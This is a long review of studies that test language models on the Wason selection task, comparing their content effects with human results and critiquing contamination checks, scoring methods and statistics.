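In the journal version of the paper, Binz and Schulz give two reasons to distrust such tests. GPT-3 had probably seen the same or similar problems in training, and slight changes to the wording could produce very different answers. They ran the model at a temperature of 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next token, so each result is a single answer to a single prompt. They did not try a social version of the selection task, so their results cannot show whether there is a content effect.

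In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas altered the puzzle more heavily so that OpenAI's GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise it. The seven cards showed 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30, and the rule was that a card with a multiple of 4 on one side is yellow on the other. The correct cards are 16, red and green. GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30.

GPT-4's choice of the 16 and the yellow card, the two that the rule names, is the usual human error. GPT-4 explained choosing the 50 and the 30 by saying that a yellow back would disprove the claim that only multiples of 4 can be yellow. That would make sense if the rule meant "if and only if", but then the 23 would need checking for the same reason, and GPT-4 wrote that the 23 did not matter. It also wrote, incorrectly, that a multiple of 4 behind the red card would not break the rule.

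Arkoudas took this and 20 other failures as proof that GPT-4 could not reason. The selection task alone supports a much weaker conclusion, because the result comes from one conversation and the new version is harder as well as less familiar. It has more cards, three correct ones instead of two, and some arithmetic, so we can't tell which change caused GPT-4 to fail.

### A letter puzzle and a postage puzzle

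Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven models in 2023 on an abstract version and a more realistic one, giving each puzzle to each model ten times. The abstract version used the vowel rule with the cards E, K, 4 and 7. In the realistic version, which they called "facilitated" because people find it easier, the solver works at a post office and must check that any letter to the USA carries at least one 90-cent stamp. The four letters show a 90-cent stamp, the word Italy, a 50-cent stamp and the word USA. The solver must turn over the last two.

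The journal version of *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gives results for each puzzle:

| Model | Correct out of 10, vowel rule | Correct out of 10, postage rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (Meta) | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters (Meta) | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters (Meta) | 1 | 4 |
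| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Bard (Google) | 0 | 0 |

Only the largest Llama 2 did better on the postage rule than on the classic puzzle. Four models did worse on it, and two failed both versions every time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had expected the models to do better on the postage rule, as people do. They suggested that the four models did better on the classic puzzle because it was in their training data.

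That may be right, but the differences are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits such low counts, gives a p-value of 0.30 for both GPT-4's drop from nine to six and the largest Llama 2's rise from one to four, so chance would often produce gaps of that size. Across all seven models, 20 of 70 answers were correct for the vowel rule and 14 of 70 for the postage rule.

The two puzzles differ in more than their content. The vowel puzzle ends with a hint to look for cards that could violate the rule, while the postage puzzle asks only which letters to turn over to check compliance. The vowel cards come in the textbook order of p, not-p, q and not-q, whereas the letters come as q, not-p, not-q and p. Binz and Schulz had already found that order alone could change an answer. The postage puzzle is also not new, as it closely resembles the 1972 British experiment with sealed letters, which textbooks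 on reasoning often describe.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also examined the models' explanations. They labelled a response "human-like" if it was right for sound reasons or wrong in the way that people usually are. Bard made the usual human error in all ten runs of the vowel puzzle. In one run of the postage puzzle, it correctly explained that the 50-cent letter and the USA letter both needed turning over, but then gave only the USA letter as its answer. The two smaller Llama 2 models each got the vowel puzzle right twice, with faulty reasoning each time. Scoring only the final answers would count Bard's postage response as wrong and these Llama responses as right.

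### Six puzzles in a larger benchmark

A later study did find the human pattern, at least in some models. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from psychology, economics and game theory. It includes six selection tasks, three abstract and three deontic, that earlier researchers had used with people. The human figures in the table also come from earlier studies.

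| | Abstract | Deontic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning model) | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning model) | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B have a larger gap between social-rule and abstract puzzles than people do. But there are only three puzzles of each kind, so 33% is one puzzle, and the whole gap comes from two abstract puzzles that each model got wrong.

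The other four models made no mistakes on either kind of puzzle. They may have no content effect, or these puzzles may be too easy to reveal one. The distilled model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B after further training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It solved all three abstract puzzles, while the original solved one, which suggests that learning to reason at length can close the gap. However, DeepSeek-V3 also showed no gap, and it is not a reasoning model.

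The deontic puzzles may also have been easy because models had learned the published answers and could get them right without reasoning about the rules. The example that Zhou and colleagues print is Griggs and Cox's drinking-age problem, with the same police officer and the same four cards, but a minimum age of 18 instead of 19.

The prompt also begins by asking the model to act like a survey participant. If this instruction led a model to imitate people, it would produce a content effect as part of the imitation. The results don't rule this out for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B.

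Zhou and colleagues checked for contamination, meaning the presence of a test problem, or a close copy with its answer, in the training corpus. They changed names and numbers in three of their other tests and gave both versions to eight models. GPT-4o scored 88% on both versions, and most of the other models' scores changed little, so they concluded that contamination had no large effect on their results.

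The selection task was not one of the three tests, so the check does not cover it. The changes were also very small. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the solver must work out how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, and in the modified version, where the patch takes 24 days, it is 23. A model that had learned from printed solutions to subtract one would get both right. Arkoudas had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which checked GPT-4's tests for contamination by searching for short strings of characters from each question. A reworded copy of a problem would pass that check, even though it reveals the answer just as well.

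### One rule in three languages

Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, moved further from the published wording. Their solver is an airline check-in agent who must make sure that passengers flying outside the US present a passport. One passenger is flying to London, one is flying to Boston, one presents a passport and one presents an ID card. The agent should check the first and the last. They tested 169 people and, in August 2025, ran three models the same number of times in each language as there were people:

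| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 29% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | about 85% | 88% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | over 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The human scores are surprisingly low. The rule is social, familiar and deontic, yet only 19% of the English-speaking participants solved this problem, whereas three quarters of American students solved the drinking-age problem. The answer options may partly explain the low scores. One option, checking that the passenger flying to Boston presented an ID card, is wrong according to the answer key but sensible at a real airport, where passengers on domestic flights also need identification. Familiarity with air travel could therefore have led people to the wrong answer.

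GPT-4o's accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower in Russian than in English, although the rule, the passengers and the logic were the same. A gap of that size between an abstract puzzle and a social one would look like a strong content effect, so tests with a single puzzle can mislead. Grander and colleagues asked the question 58 times in English, which gives a precise estimate for that wording in that language but no information about how the model would do on another social rule, or on the same rule told differently. They had no abstract puzzle for comparison, so their study cannot measure a content effect.

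The researchers tried to deal with contamination by telling the models to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and treat the question as new. The human participants did not get this instruction. It seems unlikely to work, because a model cannot unlearn its training on request. It might even help the model recognise the puzzle, by hinting that the puzzle is well known.

### How a famous solution can hide a content effect

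Contamination can inflate a model's scores, but it distorts the measured content effect only if it helps one version of the task more than the other. The letter-and-number puzzle is probably the most reprinted version of the selection task, usually with the answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. Contamination could therefore raise a model's score more on the abstract rule than on the social one, and make a real content effect look smaller than it is.

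Suppose a model recalls the printed solution with probability r, and otherwise works out an answer that is right with probability a. Its measured accuracy is then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × a

A hypothetical model that solves 20% of abstract rules and 60% of social rules by working them out has a content effect of 40 points. If it never recalls a solution, the test measures the effect correctly. If it recalls the solution to the abstract puzzle half the time and never recalls one for the social puzzle, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% on the abstract puzzle, the same as on the social one, and the measured effect disappears. If it recalls the abstract solution three quarters of the time, it scores 80% on the abstract puzzle, and the social puzzle looks harder.

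GPT-4's scores on the vowel and postage rules are consistent with this account, as is its failure on the seven-card version. Chance, differences in wording, and the greater difficulty of seven cards could also explain these results. The drinking-age problem is famous too. If GPT-4o recalled its solution but not the solutions to the abstract puzzles, contamination would have created or at least enlarged the gap that Zhou and colleagues found.

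Models can also learn the wrong answer from published explanations of the puzzle, which usually mention that most people choose the vowel and the even number. Bard's ten identical errors on the vowel rule could have come from matching the cards to the words in the rule, as people seem to do, or from text that describes this mistake.

Asking a model whether it recognises a puzzle is a weak test of whether it saw the puzzle in training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treated whether a model named the puzzle in its answers as a partial check on this. None of the seven models they tested named the selection task, while six named the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, at least once. But Claude 2 never named the Monty Hall problem and solved the classic version ten times out of ten, and GPT-4 solved an expanded version ten times out of ten without naming it. Either a model can use what it has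 learned about a puzzle without naming it, or it can solve the puzzle without having seen it, and the lack of a name doesn't show which is true. Newly written problems avoid this difficulty because no printed solution exists for either the social-rule or the abstract version.

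## New matched problems given to both models and people

Researchers at DeepMind and Stanford University wrote new selection-task problems so that a model could not have learned the answers from a textbook. The first version of their study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues), appeared in July 2022. Lampinen and colleagues then revised the preprint, adding human participants and more models. The final version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus. All three versions also cover two other reasoning tasks, including one on syllogisms.

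The first preprint tested only DeepMind's Chinchilla on the selection task, with no instructions before the question. It compared Chinchilla's answers with psychologists' published results on people. For the later versions, the team tested four more models, recruited 985 people to solve the same problems, and gave both models and people the same brief instructions.

The claim became more cautious by the time it reached a journal. Dasgupta and colleagues had written that models reflect human failures on the abstract task. In the journal abstract, Lampinen and colleagues added that people and models sometimes behave differently, especially on the selection task. They also dropped "human-like" from the title.

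### The problems

The team wrote rules of three main kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example | Cards | Correct cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A hospital worker who works as a doctor must have an MD | surgeon, janitor, MD, GED | surgeon, GED |
| Arbitrary | A card with a prime number must have a secondary colour | 11, 12, purple, red | 11, red |
| Nonsense | A card with more bem must have less stope | more bem, less bem, less stope, more stope | more bem, more stope |

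(A GED is an American certificate equivalent to finishing high school.)

Each realistic rule comes with a sentence of background. In the hospital problem, a medical inspector has to check the workers' qualifications, and the cards stand for the workers. The arbitrary rules have no background and pair, for example, plants with philosophers and web browsers with types of pants.

Both of these kinds require the solver to sort the cards into categories before applying the rule, by recognising that a surgeon is a doctor or that 11 is prime. Solvers can't do this with invented words, because nobody knows what counts as an example of bem. The team therefore printed the words themselves on the cards, as "more bem" or "less bem".

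Lampinen and colleagues report twelve rules of each kind, though their appendix lists thirteen realistic ones. They varied the order of the cards and sometimes replaced the cards with sheets of paper or coins. Each model gave 150 answers on the 25 realistic and arbitrary rules, or six per rule.

They also checked that the realistic rules were as familiar as intended. Participants rated how believable rules were from 0 to 100, and rated the realistic ones much higher than the others. A language model assigned higher probabilities to the more familiar content, which suggests that models have learned to predict what people find believable.

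The team also tested the sorting step, because the arbitrary rules would be harder for a reason unrelated to logic if models found it harder to see that 11 is prime than that a surgeon is a doctor. They asked Chinchilla questions such as whether "surgeon" or "janitor" better matches "work as a doctor". Its accuracy was similar for all kinds of rule, and slightly higher for the parts of the arbitrary ones.

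New problems do not rule out contamination for every model. The first preprint included a problem about children, video games and homework, along with its answer. Google's PaLM 2 models came out the following year, so their training data could have included it. Contamination is least likely for Chinchilla, because it already existed when the team wrote the paper that first tested it.

### How often models and people were right

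Besides Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, the team tested the medium and large versions of PaLM 2 (PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L), Flan-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Flan-PaLM 2 is PaLM 2-L with further training on following instructions. Each person and model had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

The human participants were British crowd workers whose first language was English. They took part in 2023 for £2.50, and each saw only one selection-task problem, since solving one could help with the next. The first 625 did so badly that the team recruited another 360 and offered them an extra 50p for a correct answer.

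Lampinen and colleagues plot the accuracies without printing them, but their regression tables allow an estimate. The regression gives the log-odds, x, of a correct answer on a rule of middling difficulty, and the accuracy is then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For GPT-3.5, x is −2.105 on arbitrary rules, which corresponds to 11%. Realistic content adds 3.092, so x becomes 0.987, or 73%. But some rules were much easier than others, and an average over all of them lies closer to the middle. The table below averages over the spread of difficulty that the regression estimated, so its figures are approximate:

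| Solver | Arbitrary rules | Realistic rules | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 10% | 20% | 0.01 |
| People who took up to 80 seconds | 9% | 13% | 0.24 |
| People who took longer | 17% | 38% | 0.02 |
| Chinchilla | 12% | 50% | 0.008 |
| PaLM 2-M | 16% | 45% | 0.07 |
| PaLM 2-L | 29% | 71% | 0.03 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 32% | 70% | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 64% | 0.009 |

All five models did better on realistic rules, by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant for three models but only marginally significant for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2, because their accuracy depended heavily on the individual rule. These two tended to get a rule right in most of its six versions or wrong in most of them, so their 150 answers provide little more information than 25 would, which is too few to be sure of even a large gap.

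People as a group did no better than chance, even on the realistic rules, whereas three quarters of Griggs and Cox's students solved the drinking-age problem in 1982. Some of the difference may come from the presentation, because Griggs and Cox asked students to imagine being a police officer, while these problems give one sentence about somebody else who has to check a rule. The English speakers tested by Grander and colleagues did about as badly on a passport problem that closely resembles one of the thirteen realistic rules here.

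The group with the bonus did slightly better than the first group. Accuracy on a typical arbitrary rule was about 7% in the first group and 11% in the bonus group, and on a typical realistic rule it was 14% and 22%. The improvement is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the bonus had no detectable effect on the gap between the two kinds of rule.

Response time mattered more. People who took longer were more accurate, but only those who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem beat chance, and only on realistic rules. This group was the slowest 15% of the first sample and gave 129 of the 574 answers (22%) in the pooled data for realistic and arbitrary rules.

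Realistic problems have more text, and people spent about 12 seconds longer on them. If the extra time made people more careful, it could explain the whole human effect. When Lampinen and colleagues controlled for response time, the effect was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.047). The human content effect in this study is therefore real but small, and it comes mostly from a minority of participants.

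### Nonsense rules and rules made from realistic parts

On average across the five models, accuracy was about 20 points higher on nonsense rules than on arbitrary ones, and about 32 points higher on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. If models did better only on familiar material, nonsense rules would have been the hardest, since no training corpus contains facts about bem and stope. The PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well on nonsense rules as on realistic ones, while even the slow group of people stayed near chance on nonsense rules.

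The nonsense condition is an imperfect test of unfamiliarity, though, because the solver can match "more bem" on a card to "more bem" in the rule without knowing anything about either word. When asked only to sort the cards, Chinchilla did about equally well for all kinds of rule, but sorting cards and applying a rule in a single step may be harder than doing either alone. The wording may also have made the correct cards easier to pick. In both of the nonsense rules that the team describes, one half contains "more" and the other "less", so the two correct cards share a word, such as "more bem" and "more stope". A model that merely tended to pick cards that share a word would do well on rules like these.

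The team also made two kinds of rule by altering the realistic ones. The first joins the antecedent of one rule to the consequent of another, as in a rule that doctors must have a parachute. Lampinen and colleagues call these rules "shuffled", but other researchers use that word for switched rules, so "recombined" is clearer. The second kind contradicts the ordinary rule, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit while leaving a parachute among the cards.

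In the first preprint, Chinchilla did worse on recombined rules than on realistic ones, but still well above chance. The PaLM 2 models later did better on recombined rules than on realistic ones. People did poorly on the recombined rules. No one has learned from experience or from text that doctors need parachutes, so these models did not need a familiar rule to do well. The results fit either of two explanations. The familiar parts may have been enough, or it may have been enough that many of the rules have a social form, in that they concern what people must have or do.

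The contradictory rules give better evidence that familiarity affects the answers. Accuracy on them was close to chance for models and low for people. Chinchilla's errors in the first preprint were unusual because it usually chose the right card for the first half of the rule and the wrong card for the second half. For the rule that skydivers must wear wetsuits, that means choosing the skydiver and the wetsuit, when the correct cards are the skydiver and the parachute.

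Dasgupta and colleagues point out that choosing the skydiver and the wetsuit is the right answer to the ordinary rule, as if the model had ignored the change. But a solver with a matching bias would make the same choice, because the altered rule names both. Chinchilla's errors on the other kinds of rule are evidence against matching, since they were spread fairly evenly over the two halves of the rule. Matching should have concentrated them in the second half for every kind of rule.

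### Which cards they chose

Lampinen and colleagues also compared which pairs of cards people and models chose, because accuracy alone cannot show whether models make the same mistakes as people. The next table groups the six possible pairs and gives estimates for arbitrary rules from their regression on card choices. The regression assumes that realistic content shifts the choices of people and models by the same amount, so its percentages for the correct pair differ somewhat from those in the previous table.

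| Cards chosen | Random guess | People, up to 80 seconds | People, longer | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q (matching) | 17% | 62% | 49% | 21–35% |
| p and not-q (correct) | 17% | 5% | 12% | 18–36% |
| not-p with either q or not-q | 33% | 10% | 9% | 32–49% |
| Both cards for one half of the rule | 33% | 23% | 30% | 6–10% |

Most of the quick participants turned over the two cards that the rule names, as Wason's students had done. The slower ones did so about half the time. People also quite often chose both cards for the same half of the rule, such as the prime number and the non-prime number. That choice makes little sense as logic, but they may have decided that only the first half mattered and then had to pick a second card.

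Models made both of these errors less often. Their typical mistake was to choose the not-p card together with a card for the second half of the rule, even though the rule about doctors doesn't apply to janitors. People seldom did that. A model that chose at random would make this mistake a third of the time, and the five models made it about that often or more. So the models seem to have done little to avoid the not-p card, which people find easy to dismiss.

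However, the comparison of errors depends on the scoring method. The main results use DC-PMI, but with raw probabilities the models more often chose both cards for the first half of the rule, and in some cases their errors were closer to the human ones. People and models also answered in different formats. People clicked on cards one at a time and could change their choices before continuing, while the models' answers were complete sentences naming two cards. The difference in errors suggests, but does not establish, that models and people go wrong for different reasons.

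### Checks on the method

The advantage for realistic rules remained after most of the changes the team tried. In the models they retested, removing the instructions or listing the second-half cards first made little difference to results on the selection task. The card-order result is reassuring because changing the order altered GPT-3's answer in Binz and Schulz's test.

Scoring answers by raw probability instead of DC-PMI changed the size of the effect considerably, though realistic rules were still easier. PaLM 2-L scored above 75% on every kind of rule, so its gap between realistic and arbitrary rules was at most 25 points, compared with about 42 under DC-PMI. Its difficulty with arbitrary rules was therefore partly a product of the scoring, and the figures for all five models are best read as dependent on the scoring method used.

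The team then gave Chinchilla five solved problems before each question. This enlarged the content effect, because accuracy rose noticeably on realistic rules and little, if at all, on arbitrary ones. Realistic examples helped the most. In the first preprint, five nonsense examples brought only weak improvements, although they showed the logic without distracting content. Dasgupta and colleagues compare this with Wason's experience that people kept failing the abstract task after he had shown them which cases could refute a rule.

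By contrast, prompting a strong model to write out its reasoning before answering sometimes raised its accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules to a fairly high level, which reduced the content effect. This helped most when the prompt included worked examples of exactly the reasoning the problem required. So at least some models could apply the rule to arbitrary content but failed to when they had to answer immediately.

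Lampinen and colleagues also tested several of Google's then-new Gemini models for the final version and found similar effects. Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, had low accuracy overall. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly large before content makes a significant difference on a problem this hard, since a model that gets every problem wrong cannot show a difference in accuracy between kinds of content.

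### How human the pattern is

Models and people were most alike in the direction of the effect. Every model did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, as people did on the same problems. Both groups also often chose the two cards that the rule names. Most of the more detailed comparisons on this task do not support a similarity between models and people.

If models and people found the problems hard for the same reasons, models should have failed most on the rules that people failed most. But human accuracy on a rule did not significantly predict model accuracy after controlling for the kind of rule, although it did on the other two tasks. This is a weak test, because people got so few of the problems right that their accuracy varied little between rules.

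A few rules stood out for both models and people. The rule that a French word must go with a positive number was arbitrary but easy for the models and the slower participants, and Lampinen and colleagues could not explain why. The rule that skydivers must have a parachute was realistic but surprisingly hard for everyone. With about a dozen rules of each kind, a few exceptions like these can move the averages.

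The team measured a model's confidence as the gap in log-probability between its first and second choices, after the DC-PMI correction. On the other two tasks, models were more confident about the problems that people answered quickly. On the selection task, the team found no link between confidence and either people's response times or the model's accuracy. Models were more confident about realistic rules and less confident about nonsense ones.

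Lampinen and colleagues also liken slow human answers to a model's written-out reasoning, but this comparison seems doubtful for the selection task. The people who took longest did better mainly on realistic rules, so their content effect was larger than that of the quick group (about 21 points against 4 in the estimates above). Written-out reasoning instead helped models on the arbitrary and nonsense rules, which shrank their content effect. There were hints that extra time helped people with arbitrary rules too, but the study had too few participants to confirm it.

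The study therefore gives good evidence that models have a content effect on problems they had not seen, but much weaker evidence that the effect works the same way in models as in people. The realistic problems also differ from the arbitrary ones in having a familiar rule, a story, and someone with a reason to check, and the study doesn't show which of these helps. Cosmides avoided this problem by giving her abstract rule a story too.

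The study also cannot isolate social content, because only some of its realistic rules are social. By a rough count, seven of the thirteen govern what people do, including rules about passports, driving licences and homework. Five are about things, such as meat that must not be past its date and tractors that need fuel. The remaining rule, that people in prison must be guilty, is hard to classify. Lampinen and colleagues report accuracy for each rule but do not compare the social rules with the others.

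## Separating social form from familiar content

Lampinen and colleagues' realistic rules include both social and non-social ones. Seals and Shalin wrote a set of problems to separate social form from familiarity, and presented the results in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They started from evidence that people get much more help from social rules than from rules with other familiar content. A test that mixes the two could hide this difference.

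### The 350 problems

Seals and Shalin wrote 325 new problems and took 25 from Dasgupta and colleagues.

| Kind of rule | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar social | 35 | If a person is driving, they must have a driver's licence |
| Unfamiliar social | 35 | If a person is driving, they must have a book bag |
| Familiar non-social | 35 | If the equipment is a laptop, it must have a plastic keyboard |
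| Unfamiliar non-social | 35 | If the equipment is a laptop, it must have a grass keyboard |
| Switched | 140 | If the equipment has a grass keyboard, it must be a laptop |
| Arbitrary | 70 | If a card has a type of food, it must have an outdoor activity |

The two driving rules illustrate the paper's sense of "familiar." Driving and licences often appear together in text, while driving and book bags rarely do. Both rules require a driver to have something, so only the link between the two halves has changed. Most of the problems come in similar matched sets, which differ in little except the feature under test. The 140 switched problems swap the two halves of the social and non-social rules.

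Every problem has a sentence of context, the rule and four cards. For the arbitrary rules, the context is neutral and is there to make those problems about as long as the others. This improves on the problems of Lampinen and colleagues, whose arbitrary rules had no background.

The instruction is also the same throughout, which is to pick the two cards needed to determine whether the rule is true. This makes the comparison fairer, but the instruction suits social rules badly, because a customer who breaks a rule does not make it false. In the rental-car problem, an attendant has to make sure that customers are following the rules, but the task is to determine whether the rule is true.

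### What the four cells could show

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems with familiar social rules and 20% of problems with unfamiliar non-social ones. These figures and those in the next table are invented.

| Explanation | Familiar social | Unfamiliar social | Familiar non-social | Unfamiliar non-social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only familiarity helps | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Only social form helps | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
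| Each helps separately | 60% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Neither helps without the other | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the outer columns is 40 points on every explanation, so only the two middle columns can tell the explanations apart.

The effect of familiarity is the average of the two familiar cells minus the average of the two unfamiliar ones. If each factor helps separately, familiarity adds 47.5 − 32.5 = 15 points, and the same calculation for social form gives 52.5 − 27.5 = 25 points.

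The averages mislead when familiarity and social form help only in combination. If familiarity adds 40 points on social rules and nothing on non-social rules, each factor has an average effect of 20 points, as if each helped on its own. To detect this, researchers have to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other.

If models solve the drinking rule because their training data links alcohol with being 21, their results should match the "only familiarity helps" pattern, and they should fail the book-bag rule even though it is social.

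### Results from four small models

Seals and Shalin mainly tested Guanaco, MPT, BLOOM and Falcon, four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They scored the answers with DC-PMI. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

The models solved about 30% of the social-rule problems and did worse on the non-social ones. Adding familiarity to the statistical analysis did not improve its fit to the data, and neither did adding which of the four models answered. These results look like a weak version of the pattern expected if only social form helps.

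Seals and Shalin report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of solving a problem are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so an accuracy of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. For non-social rules compared with social ones the ratio was 0.33, meaning that the odds of success were a third as high. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.33 gives odds of 0.14, which is an accuracy of about 12%. The other ratios give estimates for the switched rules:

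| Kind of rule | Odds ratio | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Social | (starting point) | 30% |
| Non-social | 0.33 compared with social | 12% |
| Switched social | 0.22 compared with social | 9% |
| Switched non-social | 2.25 compared with switched social | 18% |

Two of these estimates are below the 17% expected from random guessing. A model that must pick two cards can score clearly below that only if it tends to pick particular wrong pairs, so part of the social advantage comes from the models doing unusually badly on non-social rules.

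The estimates are rough. In the appendix, the four models average 26% on realistic rules and 19% on switched ones, which is higher than the estimates imply. The appendix labels the realistic scores "SR", which stands for social rules elsewhere in the paper, but they probably cover all 140 realistic problems, social and non-social. Some of the scores are 15%, which is impossible with only the 70 social problems, since 10 correct answers make 14% and 11 make 16%.

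The 95% confidence intervals printed for these three ratios are also too narrow. They extend only about one standard error in each direction, and a 95% interval needs about two. For the ratio of 0.33, the printed interval is 0.22 to 0.44, but the interval calculated from the test statistic is about 0.17 to 0.63. All three differences remain statistically significant after this correction.

Seals and Shalin conclude that social content helps models less than it helps people, on the grounds that over 70% of people solve the drinking-age problem. But that figure comes from a single problem, and Seals and Shalin did not test people on the problems they gave the models. People solved only about 20% of the realistic problems in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, so they might not have done much better than the models on Seals and Shalin's problems.

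### Switched rules

Switching the two halves of a rule changes its logic but keeps its words, so it should make little difference if the models were only associating words that often occur together, such as "driving" and "licence". But on social rules, switching cut the odds of success to about a fifth. The models also did better on switched non-social rules than on switched social ones, reversing the social advantage.

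Seals and Shalin compare this drop with Cosmides's finding that people rarely give the logical answer to a switched social contract. But people in those experiments could sensibly look for the cheater instead. Switching the licence rule gives "if a person has a licence, they may drive". The correct answers are then the licence holder and the person who isn't driving, while anyone looking for a rule-breaker would check the driver and the person without a licence. A model that looked for rule-breakers would score zero, even though its choice was sensible.

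Testing whether the models did this requires knowing how often they chose exactly those two cards. That can't be worked out from the figures Seals and Shalin report, which are how often the models were right and how often they picked at least one card for the first half of the rule.

Their examples are also inconsistent about which direction is standard. In the main text, a standard social rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must pay a cost, as in Cosmides's social contracts, and a switched rule says that anyone who has paid the cost may have the benefit. The appendix reverses this. Its example of a familiar social rule puts the requirement first (a customer over 25 can drive a rental car), and its example of a switched rule is an ordinary social contract (a customer who can drive a rental car must be over 25).

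If most of the social rules resemble the rental-car example, the models did better when the answer key marked an unhelpful answer as correct and worse when logic and common sense agreed, which would be the opposite of the human pattern. If most resemble the licence rule, the drop in performance fits the human pattern. The switched rules show that the order of the two halves affects the models' answers, so word association alone cannot explain them. It is unclear whether the models were checking for cheaters.

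### Describing the cards

Seals and Shalin also tried to help the models by describing the cards more fully. The "front" version adds sentences before the answer options describing what each card shows, for example that the first card has "15 years old" on the front. The "back" version describes what kind of thing is on the hidden side, such as an unknown age. A fourth version includes both descriptions. Mentioning the unknown age behind "driving rental car" might help a person, because it suggests that the driver could be underage.

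The descriptions did not help the models. These are the average scores of the four models, calculated from the appendix:

| Presentation | Arbitrary | Switched | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 19% | 26% |
| Front described | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| Back described | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Both described | 12% | 18% | 17% |

Realistic rules lost their advantage over switched rules when the text described the fronts or backs of the cards, and in the last two versions the models did no better than chance on realistic rules. This content effect is fragile because it depends on presenting the cards as a plain list. When all four presentations were analyzed together, the overall difference between social and non-social rules was no longer statistically significant, but the interaction between social form and switching was.

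Seals and Shalin also counted how often a model picked at least one of the two cards for the first half of the rule, p or not-p. Older experiments found that people nearly always do. The models' choices varied with content and presentation, which the researchers treat as a sign that models have biases of their own. They write that models picked these cards less often on arbitrary and realistic rules than on social ones, but their test comparing social with non-social rules found no significant overall difference.

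The contrast with people may also be weaker than suggested. Five of the six possible pairs of cards contain at least one card for the first half of the rule, so a random pair would include one 83% of the time. When Lampinen and colleagues required people to choose exactly two cards, some chose both cards for the second half.

### Why the missing familiarity effect is weak evidence

Familiarity had no detectable effect in these experiments, but that does not show it has no effect. Seals and Shalin combined familiar and unfamiliar rules in their charts and tables after the statistical test, so the size of any remaining difference between the two kinds of rule is unknown.

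The test could have missed a fairly large difference. Four models each answered the 35 problems in each of the four cells, giving 140 answers per cell. If the models' true accuracy were 30% on familiar social rules and 20% on unfamiliar ones, and their answers were independent, a standard test comparing the two cells would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 290 answers per cell. This calculation is simplified, since matched problems can make the comparison more precise and models that make the same mistakes can make it less precise.

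The low scores are a further difficulty. Correcting an accuracy of 30% for guessing gives 0.16, so the models solved only about one in six social-rule problems other than by guessing. If familiar content helps by making rules easier to apply correctly, it cannot do much for a model that can hardly apply rules at all. Lampinen and colleagues made a similar point about Gemma, another model with 7 billion parameters.

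Seals and Shalin conclude from the models' low scores that having read about a relationship is not enough to solve a problem about it. All the words in their problems are common, and a training corpus plausibly contains many of the relationships, especially the social ones, yet the models failed most of the time. Their conclusion seems right for these models, but familiarity could still help larger models that can do the task.

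The unfamiliar rules are also unfamiliar only in what they pair together. Drivers don't normally need book bags, but "driving" and "book bag" are ordinary words, and a training corpus presumably contains many sentences saying that people who do one thing must have another. An attendant who checks whether customers are following the rules is familiar too. The experiment therefore tests whether models need to have seen the particular pairing before. Like Cosmides's cassava-root rule, it leaves open a more general familiarity explanation, that a pattern learned from many social rules carries over to new ones.

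A stronger test would also separate rules that are merely odd from rules that contradict what everyone knows. A school could adopt an odd book-bag rule, but a rule that customers over 25 must be in elementary school is absurd, as is a laptop with a grass keyboard. Lampinen and colleagues found that their models did well on odd combinations, such as doctors with parachutes, but performed close to chance when a rule contradicted the ordinary one. If the unfamiliar rules include both kinds, the combined results could hide an effect that occurs with only one of them.

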